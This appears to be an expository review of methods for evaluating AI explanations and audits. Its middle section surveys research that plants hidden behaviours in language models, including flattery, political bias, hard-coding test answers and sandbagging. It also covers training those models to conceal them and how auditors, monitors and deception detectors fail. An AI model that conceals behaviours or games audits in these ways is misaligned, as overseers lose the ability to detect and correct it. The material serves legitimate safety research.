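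Senoner and colleagues chose the factory task for this comparison because a lay person can compare a product with the reference picture. They thought lay people could hardly do the same with chest X-rays, since healthy chests can look very different from one another. In their separate experiment with 113 radiologists, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, but the radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes with it (50.8%) than without it (57.7%). The heatmap's benefit for catching mistakes, which both groups showed in the factory task, therefore did not carry over to X-rays.

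Other comparisons have found that expertise changes the effect of an explanation. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) cites a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations raised trust among domain experts but not among non-experts. A sample of lay people would have missed that effect. In Xu and colleagues' skin-condition experiments, a lay sample would instead have exaggerated how much physicians rely on the AI.

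Some studies change the task along with the participants, so any difference in results could come from either. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes a lay study in which people played Blackjack and an expert study with a real-world task. The lay study had eight groups and the expert study had two, which shows the practical appeal of lay participants.

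Suresh and colleagues proposed that medical students or residents could replace doctors because they share formal medical knowledge. The factory result shows that shared knowledge isn't always necessary, since the online workers presumably had no training in electronics inspection, but it doesn't test the claim that shared knowledge can be sufficient. That would require giving medical students and doctors the same explanations and checking whether the explanations rank in the same order by how much they help each group. Such a comparison is hard to find, so students remain a plausible but unproven substitute.

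### Language models as participants

Since 2024, several groups have used language models in place of human participants. A SimEvals algorithm learns the task from correct answers, whereas a language model receives roughly what a person would see and responds as a participant. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. How closely the models matched people depended on the choice of model, its memory and how much its answers varied.

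Kenny and colleagues ran a broader test with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, on adaptations of five published studies. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

| What the original study measured | Original participants | Average correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
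| How much people improved a model by editing its training data | 70 healthcare professionals | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
| What people learned from explanations about blood alcohol | Non-experts | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| How accurately people classified cases with AI advice | Non-experts | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
| How likely people were to watch a recommended film | Non-experts | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a refused loan | Non-experts in Japan | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

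These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate. The first three studies ranked only three conditions, so a model that ordered them at random would get a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time. The models did better than that, but they probably share much of their training data, so they aren't 14 independent tests. The loan figure instead measures whether a model was less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. People showed this tendency only moderately, so a stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to people.

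Kenny and colleagues treated the human rankings as fixed, so the confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in those rankings. In the blood-alcohol study, the three groups of people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, and the order might have been different with another sample of people. Asking a model the same question hundreds of times shows how consistent the model is but, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't reproduce the differences between people.

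When the models had to improve a classifier over five attempts, they had trouble interpreting the information and using feedback from earlier attempts. Only five of the 14 models had a clearly positive correlation, and two recent ones, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, had negative correlations. The classifier study was also the only one of the five whose original participants were professionals. In a second version of the AI-advice study, which used short biographies, the models were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues moved this version to an appendix, which probably makes the average in the table look better.

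A model's training data may also have included the original study's results, including which explanation performed best. Kenny and colleagues reduced this risk in the blood-alcohol task by inventing new data with unnamed features. The film study dates from 2000, and the model's exposure to it in training could have contributed to the high correlation.

Simulated participants can also fail outside tests of explanations. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people in an experiment on software that learns a user's preferred writing style. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth in the model's writing and judgments, which kept it from simulating people accurately. They present the experiment as a case study of these difficulties, not as a verdict on simulated participants.

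*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) raises the more general objection that language models can't simulate people in situations too far from their training data. If that is right, the models will be least reliable for new kinds of explanation, which are the ones researchers most want to test. Studies that reproduce published results can't settle whether the objection is right. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to score explanations based on concepts, more modestly presents the models as an approximation that can help researchers decide whether a human study is worth paying for.

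### Choosing a substitute, and testing one

| Substitute | Use with some support | Use without good support |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model instead of making a decision | Testing whether people can predict the model | Choosing an explanation for decisions, or learning which one users will prefer |
| A trained algorithm | Finding explanations that contain the needed information | Estimating how much people will benefit |
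| Online workers for experts | Visual tasks whose materials supply the necessary knowledge | Tasks that require expertise, or estimates of how far experts will rely on the AI |
| Medical students for doctors | Piloting a study that depends on textbook knowledge | Final claims about doctors |
| Language models | Shortlisting very different explanations for lay users | Replacing professionals, or separating similar methods |

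A hospital could test stand-in tasks and participants in one study, using one diagnostic model, one set of patient cases and five conditions (four explanations and no explanation). It would randomly assign each doctor and medical student to one condition and one of two tasks, predicting the model's output or deciding whether to accept it. Everyone would receive the same pay, and only the instructions about the task would differ. The hospital would compare the groups' accuracy on all cases and on just the cases where the model is wrong, since Buçinca and colleagues found a difference only in the latter.

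The hospital should obtain rankings from a trained algorithm and a language model before it collects any human data, so that the results can't influence either ranking. With five conditions, a substitute would match the doctors' full ranking by luck one time in 120, compared with one time in six with three conditions.

Such a study needs many participants because it tests whether two groups gain by different amounts. Detecting a difference between two gains takes about four times as many people as detecting a single gain of the same size. If 48 people were enough to detect a gain of 8 points, detecting that one group gained 8 points more than another would take about 192, and detecting a difference of 4 points would take about 768. A hospital with few doctors could start with two explanations that it expects to differ widely and add the others only if the students rank those two correctly.

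If the students ranked the explanations differently from the doctors, the hospital could investigate why with a design like the one in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023). Researchers taught computer science students, but not doctors, to tell male butterflies from female ones, which made the students the experts for that task. The hospital could similarly train half of its medical students on past cases where the model went wrong. If those students then ranked the explanations as the doctors did and the others didn't, the untrained students' rankings would have differed because they lacked experience with the model's mistakes, and the hospital could give future participants the same training.

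## Whether language models with planted behaviours are realistic tests

An audit of a language model before its release is hard to score because nobody knows what faults the model has. If the auditor finds three, nobody can tell how many she missed. To create a test they can score, researchers train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour, then ask an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it. Many papers call a model with a planted behaviour a "model organism".

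Planted faults enter a model in a different way from the faults auditors worry about, so they might be easier to find than natural faults. They might also be easier for some tools to find than for others, in which case the test could lead auditors to choose the wrong tool.

### Planting a behaviour and scoring the search

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some flatter every user, some give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and some subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

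The researchers planted the behaviours in two ways. For half of the models, they trained Llama on 3,000 conversations in which another language model acted out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. For the other half, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. When they told Llama that it was PRISM-4, Llama behaved as the documents described.

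The resulting models often confessed when asked, which a model concealing a behaviour presumably wouldn't do. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added concealment training. They used an automated attacker to extract confessions, had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A stricter version also penalised the original confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training.

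At the end of an audit, the auditor submits ten guesses and succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. This rule is lenient, because in real work an auditor with one correct suspicion and nine wrong ones would send developers after nine false leads. Every model in the set also has a planted behaviour, so the score can't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound model. The rule is harsh in another respect, because an auditor gets no credit for finding a flaw that Llama already had.

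### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which AuditBench extends, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models and to conceal this aim. Reward models are systems that grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it.

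Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the exercise. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that requires no access to the model's activations, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

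The exercise was realistic in that the teams, like real auditors, didn't know what they were looking for and could combine several methods. But four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed, and a team's success with several tools doesn't show which ones it needed. The result may also depend on which behaviour is planted. In a similar game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, auditors who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

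Human teams can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model to AI agents, which can start each search from scratch.

### An AI agent as the user

Sheshadri and colleagues also used an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. The agent could always chat with the target model. The group then added one tool at a time and ran 16 audits per model with each tool. Comparing these results with those from chat alone measures each tool's incremental utility.

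Three of the tools work without access to the model's activations. In the first, the model writes the user's message. In the second, text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In the third, prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer. Each tool came in a basic version and a version with a helper, a second language model that generated many varied prompts and returned all the results.

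| What the agent had | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools were less useful, and their value depended on how the group had trained the target model. On models trained with documents and the milder form of concealment training, the five tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the stricter form, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

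Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. When the agent had to find a model's bias against AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. However, this was one of 12 models on which the group had refined its tools, so the result may overstate how much the autoencoder helps. Two of the helper tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues call their most important finding a "tool-to-agent gap". Some tools produced relevant evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent. One reason was that the agent often left tools unused, and it never tried basic text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Tools could also distract it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other audits, the agent saw good evidence but didn't understand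 what it implied. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, and the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

The agent is therefore a new kind of user, and like the human participants in earlier studies, it can fail to use information in an explanation. A tool's score depends on the agent, its instructions and how the tool filters its output, so researchers have to test them together. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve. If so, rankings from Haiku 4.5 may not hold for a stronger agent, and they are weak evidence about human auditors. It would help to record separately whether the agent called the tool, whether the output contained evidence, and whether the agent drew the right conclusion,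 since each failure has a different remedy.

Running more audits won't solve the sampling problem, because the 896 audits behind each tool's overall score cover only 14 behaviours and mainly one base model. The fraud study was similarly limited, with thousands of decisions made by only three analysts.

### The traces that narrow training leaves

Researchers usually plant behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on data about a single subject. The most direct evidence that the resulting models are unrealistic comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which examined 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, and others gave risky financial advice or played a word-guessing game.

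The method compares each model with the version that existed before fine-tuning. Both read the same 10,000 passages of random web text, which have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five positions j in a passage, the researchers compute the average difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

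They then interpret δⱼ by converting it into the words it most resembles, and by steering the fine-tuned model with it while the model answers an unrelated request. At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. When the researchers asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, steering made it produce something like a baking manual. Neither procedure should have revealed much if the fine-tuning had affected only conversations about cakes.

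An AI agent that received these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without them identified it for 39%, even though it could send each model 50 prompts and the first agent could send only five. The agents had the original model for comparison, which an outside auditor often won't have.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Because every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring text about cakes. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along δⱼ with the original model's values. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, as expected, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text.

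Broad training doesn't seem to have this effect. The group found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. A tool that succeeds by relying on these traces may therefore fail on a fault that arose during normal development.

Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts greatly reduced them, and with equal amounts the agents mostly failed. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, whose traces disappeared fastest. The models may therefore have become more realistic partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

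### Harder recipes and less damaged models

Szablewski and colleagues addressed that problem by adjusting each of seven training recipes until models with the same planted habit showed it about equally often. They planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, in two small models of about 1 billion parameters.

The habit was still much easier to find with some recipes than with others, and the ranking of the recipes changed with the habit, the base model and the tool. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data didn't reliably make the habit harder to find. Across eight comparisons using an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), the added data lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

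Two other changes had a clearer effect. In one, the researchers worked the habit into the data OLMo's developers had used for a normal stage of training, instead of adding a separate stage at the end. This usually gave some of the lowest scores. In the other, called distillation, they trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the habit. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in the distilled models, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly.

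A training recipe that makes planted faults harder to find isn't necessarily more realistic, because nobody knows how easily a tool should find a natural fault. The case for integrated training is that it resembles how a model might acquire a fault in practice. That case is weaker for distillation, but distillation is much cheaper and may avoid the odd writing style of purpose-made training data. Szablewski and colleagues sensibly recommend testing tools on several recipes, which at least reveals when a result depends on one of them.

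Planting a behaviour can also damage a model's other abilities. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some of these models had learned to answer only yes or no, and gave no reason when asked for one. An auditor could ask a normal model for its reasoning, so tests on these models might exaggerate the need for interpretability tools.

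Wang and colleagues want researchers to check that a planted-behaviour model keeps its general knowledge and conversational ability, and that its written reasoning and activations stay close to the original's. They advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because it changed the style of the models' reasoning in all six of their comparisons. Their own remedy is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

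W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(fine-tuned)

The behaviour is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. In one model with a planted bias about patients' ages, lowering q to 0.8 made the model more like the original, and the behaviour stayed about as frequent. At 0.6 and below, the behaviour became too rare.

They applied these checks to 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily when the patient is a woman. A medical model could plausibly learn such a bias, although the test still used multiple-choice questions. More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. Among models with a racial bias, those with better medical knowledge tended to show more signs of the bias in their activations (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, those with better conversational ability tended to show fewer signs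 (−0.40).

Similarity to the original model is also a debatable standard of realism. Normal training changes a model in many ways at once, so a fault that arises naturally might come with large changes elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only proxies and that researchers could over-optimise for them.

### Trustworthy examples of deception

The tests above measure whether a tool can find a behaviour such as flattery, which researchers can identify without knowing what the model believes. To test a deception detector, they also have to establish what the model believes and what it is trying to do. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't have enough examples that can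 be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, which are needed to score a detector.

One difficulty is telling whether a planted behaviour is a strategy or a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Likewise, a dog that whines at the door when it wants to play outside may have learned only that whining gets it let out. An experimenter could test this by changing what the owner seems to believe and seeing whether the dog's behaviour changes. Similar experiments are possible with language models but take careful work.

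Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false answer is a lie. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked it who would probably write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. A detector that does not flag this answer as a lie may be right, but it would be counted as wrong under the benchmark's label.

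Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under most questioning. Its answers may have been sincere, even though they contradicted what it said elsewhere.

One solution is to label an answer as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this useful for current models but incomplete, because any deception the model doesn't state is labelled honest. Suppose a model deceives in 100 conversations and states its intention in 60 of them. A detector that recognises only stated intentions would appear to catch all the deception when it actually catches 60%. A perfect detector would flag all 100 conversations, but 40 of its correct detections would count as false alarms.

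Planting a belief doesn't remove the difficulty either. Fine-tuning shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes, and researchers have to check a planted belief by the same uncertain methods as any other. Training the model to conceal the belief makes checking harder, since the model will no longer state it. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, researchers can train a model to believe that the user is a woman, then look for signs of that belief in the advice it gives, even if it won't state the belief.

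### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid artificial training by studying faults that arose on their own, but they then have to work out what the fault is. Smith and colleagues discuss an intermediate case from Farquhar and colleagues, in which one copy of a model summarises loan applications and another decides on them. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. Nobody had shown it how to do this, and the monitor didn't detect it, but the behaviour could be either a plan to conceal information or just a habit that earned rewards.

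Smith and colleagues suggest the narrower aim of specifying observable behaviours in current models and testing whether a detector finds them. For the loan model, a researcher could ask whether a tool detects that nationality affects the tone of the summary. She could verify the answer by changing only the nationality, without having to determine what the model intended.

Developers' audits before release are the most realistic tests. Developers report some of this work in the system cards they publish with new models. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic's staff learned from steering that they couldn't trust the 0% rate of misbehaviour in their usual tests. But nobody had a complete list of the model's faults, so the audit couldn't show what share of them the method would find, and it couldn't rule out faults the method didn't find.

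A developer could reduce this uncertainty by having two teams audit the same model separately. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Teams with similar tools will tend to find the same easy faults, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also leaves out any fault that neither team's tools can detect.

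Another option is to plant a harmless habit in a copy of the company's own model during its normal training, and give that copy to the usual auditors without telling them. The auditors would work with realistic tools and under realistic conditions, and their findings could be checked against a known answer. Szablewski and colleagues used integrated training to carry out a small public version of the planting step, though their models are far smaller than those companies release.

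### What each kind of test can support

| Test | Claim that a good result can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviours, one training recipe | The tool finds such behaviours in models trained this way | Whether it was reading traces of the recipe |
| Planted behaviours, several recipes of matched strength | The tool's success doesn't depend on a single recipe | Whether natural faults resemble any of them |
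| An AI agent with and without the tool | The tool helps this agent in this workflow | Whether it helps other agents or people |
| Deception in role-play or stated in written reasoning | The detector recognises acted or stated deception | Whether it detects silent, strategic deception |
| A developer's audit of its own model | The model has the faults that the auditors confirmed | How many faults they missed |

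Failure on planted behaviours is more conclusive than success only if planting made the behaviours easier for the tool to find, since a tool that misses an easy fault should also miss a harder one. Planting probably did make them easier to find for tools that compare activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. It is less clear that it did for the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into words. When Wang and colleagues retrained the car-buying models in a way that damaged them less, the logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability, so some of its earlier failures may have been due to the damage.

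## How far the result of one realistic study reaches

The second fraud study is good evidence about one retailer because it used that retailer's own analysts, records and fraud rate. The same features make its result hard to apply elsewhere. A bank that reviews card payments has different staff, a different model and a different fraud rate, and nobody knows which of these differences would change the result. Researchers usually make a study more realistic by fitting it more closely to one workplace, which makes it less clear how far the result applies to others.

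### Saying where a result should hold

Holleman and colleagues argue that calling a study "real-world" does nothing to solve this problem. They cite a study in which pairs of people baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. Its researchers wrote that they could not generalise about how much people look at a partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues object that real-world interactions are not a clearly defined category. They would rather describe attention separately in baking a cake, sharing a meal and sitting in a waiting room, and then look for what these have in common. The claim that explanations help "in real use" is also poorly defined, since real use includes reviewing orders, reading brain scans and auditing a language model.

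Brunswik's representative design requires researchers to specify the range of conditions to which a result should apply. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons and colleagues (2017) propose that every empirical paper include a statement that identifies and justifies the populations its findings should apply to. These include populations of situations and stimuli as well as people. Simons and colleagues argue that without such a statement, readers are left to assume the broadest possible generalisation.

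For the second fraud study, the statement might read: "The findings should hold for experienced analysts at this retailer who review orders with a fraud rate of about 15% and can escalate difficult ones. They may not hold for new analysts, who could rely on explanations more, or for workplaces where analysts get regular feedback on their mistakes."

According to FORRT's glossary entry *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, readers should assume that any condition left out of the statement is irrelevant to whether the effect will replicate. If the statement didn't mention the fraud rate, the researchers would be claiming that the result holds at any fraud rate. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* adds that setting these limits in advance prevents later arguments about whether a repeat of the study was close enough to count.

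The proposal's weakness is that researchers often have to guess the limits of their findings. SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* asks for empirical or theoretical reasons to expect that findings will vary between samples, but a single study at one retailer can't supply empirical reasons, which require results from many settings.

### How much results vary

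A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. The three meta-analyses discussed here express each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a gain of one percentage point.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, started with 393 articles and could use nine. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, had 27. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked more broadly at people working with AI, with or without explanations, and used 106 experiments from 74 papers.

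| Comparison | Source | Results pooled | Average effect (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation, against AI alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| AI with explanation, against AI alone | Haag | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| AI with explanation, against no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| AI with explanation, against no AI | Haag | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
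| Person with AI, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |

In the first two rows, "AI alone" means participants saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so these rows measure incremental utility. The last column, I², is the share of the variation between results that isn't explained by chance differences between samples of participants.

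On average, then, AI advice helps people a good deal, and explanations add very little to it. Even the small gain in Haag's data may be an overestimate. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not significant, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk.

Two of the 11 comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues pooled tested a confidence rating, which is only loosely an explanation, and one of those two had the most weight of all 11. Both meta-analyses of explanations left out studies in which the same people worked under several conditions. This is a sensible precaution against practice effects, but it would exclude the fraud studies, and it tends to exclude studies with few experts, who often have to take part in every condition.

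Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between results with explanations (−0.25) and without them (−0.21), and suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. This comparison is less direct than the other two because it is mostly between different experiments with different tasks. An average difference near zero is also a poor reason to study explanations less if they help in some settings and do harm in others.

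There is some evidence that the effect of an explanation changes with the task. Alufaisan and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested the same kind of if-then rules on two tasks. When people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, those who saw only the AI's prediction were right 63.9% of the time, and those who also saw the rules were right 60.0% of the time. When people predicted income from census data, accuracy was 70% without the rules and 73% with them. In Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, these are effects of −0.55 and +0.28, and the difference between them is too large to be easily explained by chance.

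Vaccaro and colleagues describe a similar contrast for AI advice in general. A study by Cabrera and colleagues kept the interface, the source of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

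### Predicting the effect in a new setting

The confidence intervals in the table describe the average across settings. A hospital deciding whether to add explanations to its own system needs a prediction interval, which estimates the range in which the effect in one new setting is likely to fall:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ is the average effect, SE is its standard error, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between settings. The multiplier t depends on the number of results and is 2.26 for 11 of them. Schemmer and colleagues report an average of 0.07 and a τ² of 0.0737 for explanations against AI alone. The standard error follows from their confidence interval:

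SE = (0.30 + 0.15) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.115

The prediction interval is therefore

0.07 ± 2.26 × √(0.0737 + 0.0132) ≈ 0.07 ± 0.67

or about −0.60 to 0.74. Schemmer and colleagues give −0.59 to 0.74, and the difference is rounding. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the hospital should expect anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 7. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, explanations would make people worse in roughly 40% of settings.

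More studies of the same kind would narrow this interval only slightly. Even if researchers knew the average and τ² exactly, the interval would still run from −0.46 to 0.60, because the settings differ.

Haag's larger collection suggests a somewhat narrower range. If its 68 comparisons were about equally precise, the published figures imply a τ² of about 0.05 and a prediction interval of roughly −0.35 to 0.53. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, I² fell to 15%, and the same rough method gives an interval of about −0.1 to 0.3. This narrower interval would be reassuring if the five results were errors, but if they came from settings where explanations really had large effects, a hospital would need to know about those results most of all.

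These intervals have two weaknesses. Eleven results are too few to estimate τ² well, and Schemmer and colleagues' 95% interval for it runs from 0.01 to 0.54. The calculation also treats the new setting as a random draw from the same population as the old ones, which included dog breeds, toxic comments and photographs of food. That assumption is hard to defend for a hospital ward. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly warn that the tasks and people researchers choose to study may not represent how organisations use AI.

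The blog post *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences* recommends considering variation between settings even when the data come from only one experiment. Suppose a trial at one hospital were large enough to measure the effect there perfectly, at 0.30. With Schemmer and colleagues' τ of 0.27, the true effects in two settings differ with a standard deviation of √2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.38. From this trial alone, the effect at a second hospital could plausibly be anywhere from −0.45 to 1.05. Recruiting more doctors at the first hospital wouldn't narrow that range.

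### Grading methods by how far they transfer

Another approach is to grade the method itself on whether it has worked in more than one setting. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes TRUST, a scheme whose five tiers are meant to require progressively stronger evidence. The paper's main example is the iterative random forest, a method for finding combinations of factors that matter together in biology.

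A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on a prediction. The iterative version trains the forest repeatedly, each time favouring the inputs that were most useful in the previous round. It then finds inputs that repeatedly appear together on the same path through a tree, and keeps only the combinations that recur when researchers resample the data. Sanchez and Yu discuss three uses: finding stretches of DNA that regulate genes in fruit-fly embryos, predicting how human cells splice RNA, and finding genes that act together in a disease that thickens the heart muscle.

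| Tier | What the method needs | Evidence for the iterative random forest | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | An accurate model, a faithful description of it, and relevance to a particular user and task | It predicted as well as ordinary random forests or better | Robust |
| 2. Rigorous epistemic grounding | Output that independent experts can check efficiently and without bias | Biologists reviewed the heart findings blind, mixed with random and mid-ranked ones | Partial |
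| 3. Unifying semantic understanding | Stable output that different stakeholders understand in the same way | It reports recurring combinations as logical rules | Robust |
| 4. Scope transferability | Success on dozens of varied tasks, some with known answers, and clear limits | Three biological problems and some simulations | Partial |
| 5. Targeted prospective and external validation | Findings that lead to new experiments or interventions, which then confirm them | Laboratory tests confirmed 4 of 5 heart findings; published experiments supported 80% of 20 fruit-fly pairs | Robust |

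Tiers 4 and 5 matter most for scope. Sanchez and Yu point out that developers have tested ordinary prediction models on dozens or hundreds of datasets, but often test interpretability methods on only a handful of examples. Tier 5 is also valuable because a method can't fit its output to the result of an experiment nobody has run yet.

The top grade for Tier 5 is somewhat generous. The fruit-fly figure comes from already published experiments, so it is external but not prospective evidence, and Sanchez and Yu also count the comparison with the literature towards Tier 2. The heart experiments fit the tier much better, but four successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Sanchez and Yu don't say how many low-ranked combinations would have passed the same laboratory tests, which would show how much the ranking contributed.

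The paper states openly that the development of the iterative random forest inspired the scheme. Yu also helped develop that method, so the good grades it receives are weak evidence that the scheme works. She co-authored the papers behind the other three graded methods too, and none of those did as well overall, so the paper doesn't simply favor her work. But a fairer test would have independent raters grade methods from other groups, and then check whether highly graded methods did better in new settings.

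A method can also receive the top grade for a higher tier without receiving it for the lower ones. One of the other methods, generative causal testing, proposes which concept activates a brain region, then tests this by measuring how the brain responds to stories written to evoke that concept. It receives the top grade for Tier 5 but only partial grades for the four tiers below. All four methods receive partial grades for transfer, so even a method that has succeeded in experiments may be proven for only a narrow range of uses.

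### Three ways to deal with limited reach

Researchers who want to claim that a method works beyond the setting they studied can run many cheap studies, run a few realistic ones in deliberately varied settings, or limit how far they generalize.

Many cheap studies can estimate an average precisely, but only across settings that are cheap to study. A hundred experiments with online workers would leave a hospital unsure whether doctors respond the same way. Cheap studies are more useful for discovering what makes results vary. Vaccaro and colleagues needed a large collection of experiments to find that results depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task alone.

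Realistic studies cost more, but researchers can often estimate the average effect more precisely with the same number of participants by spreading them across more workplaces. Suppose 400 people are available and half of them will see explanations. With J workplaces, n people per group in each, and Schemmer and colleagues' τ², the standard error of the average effect is about √[(τ² + 2/n) / J].

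| Design | People per group in each workplace | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 workplace | 200 | 0.29 |
| 5 workplaces | 40 | 0.16 |
| 10 workplaces | 20 | 0.13 |

Studying five workplaces instead of one nearly halves the uncertainty about the average, even with the same total number of participants. Going from five to ten helps much less and means persuading five more organisations to take part. The formula also assumes the workplaces are a random sample, which they rarely are.

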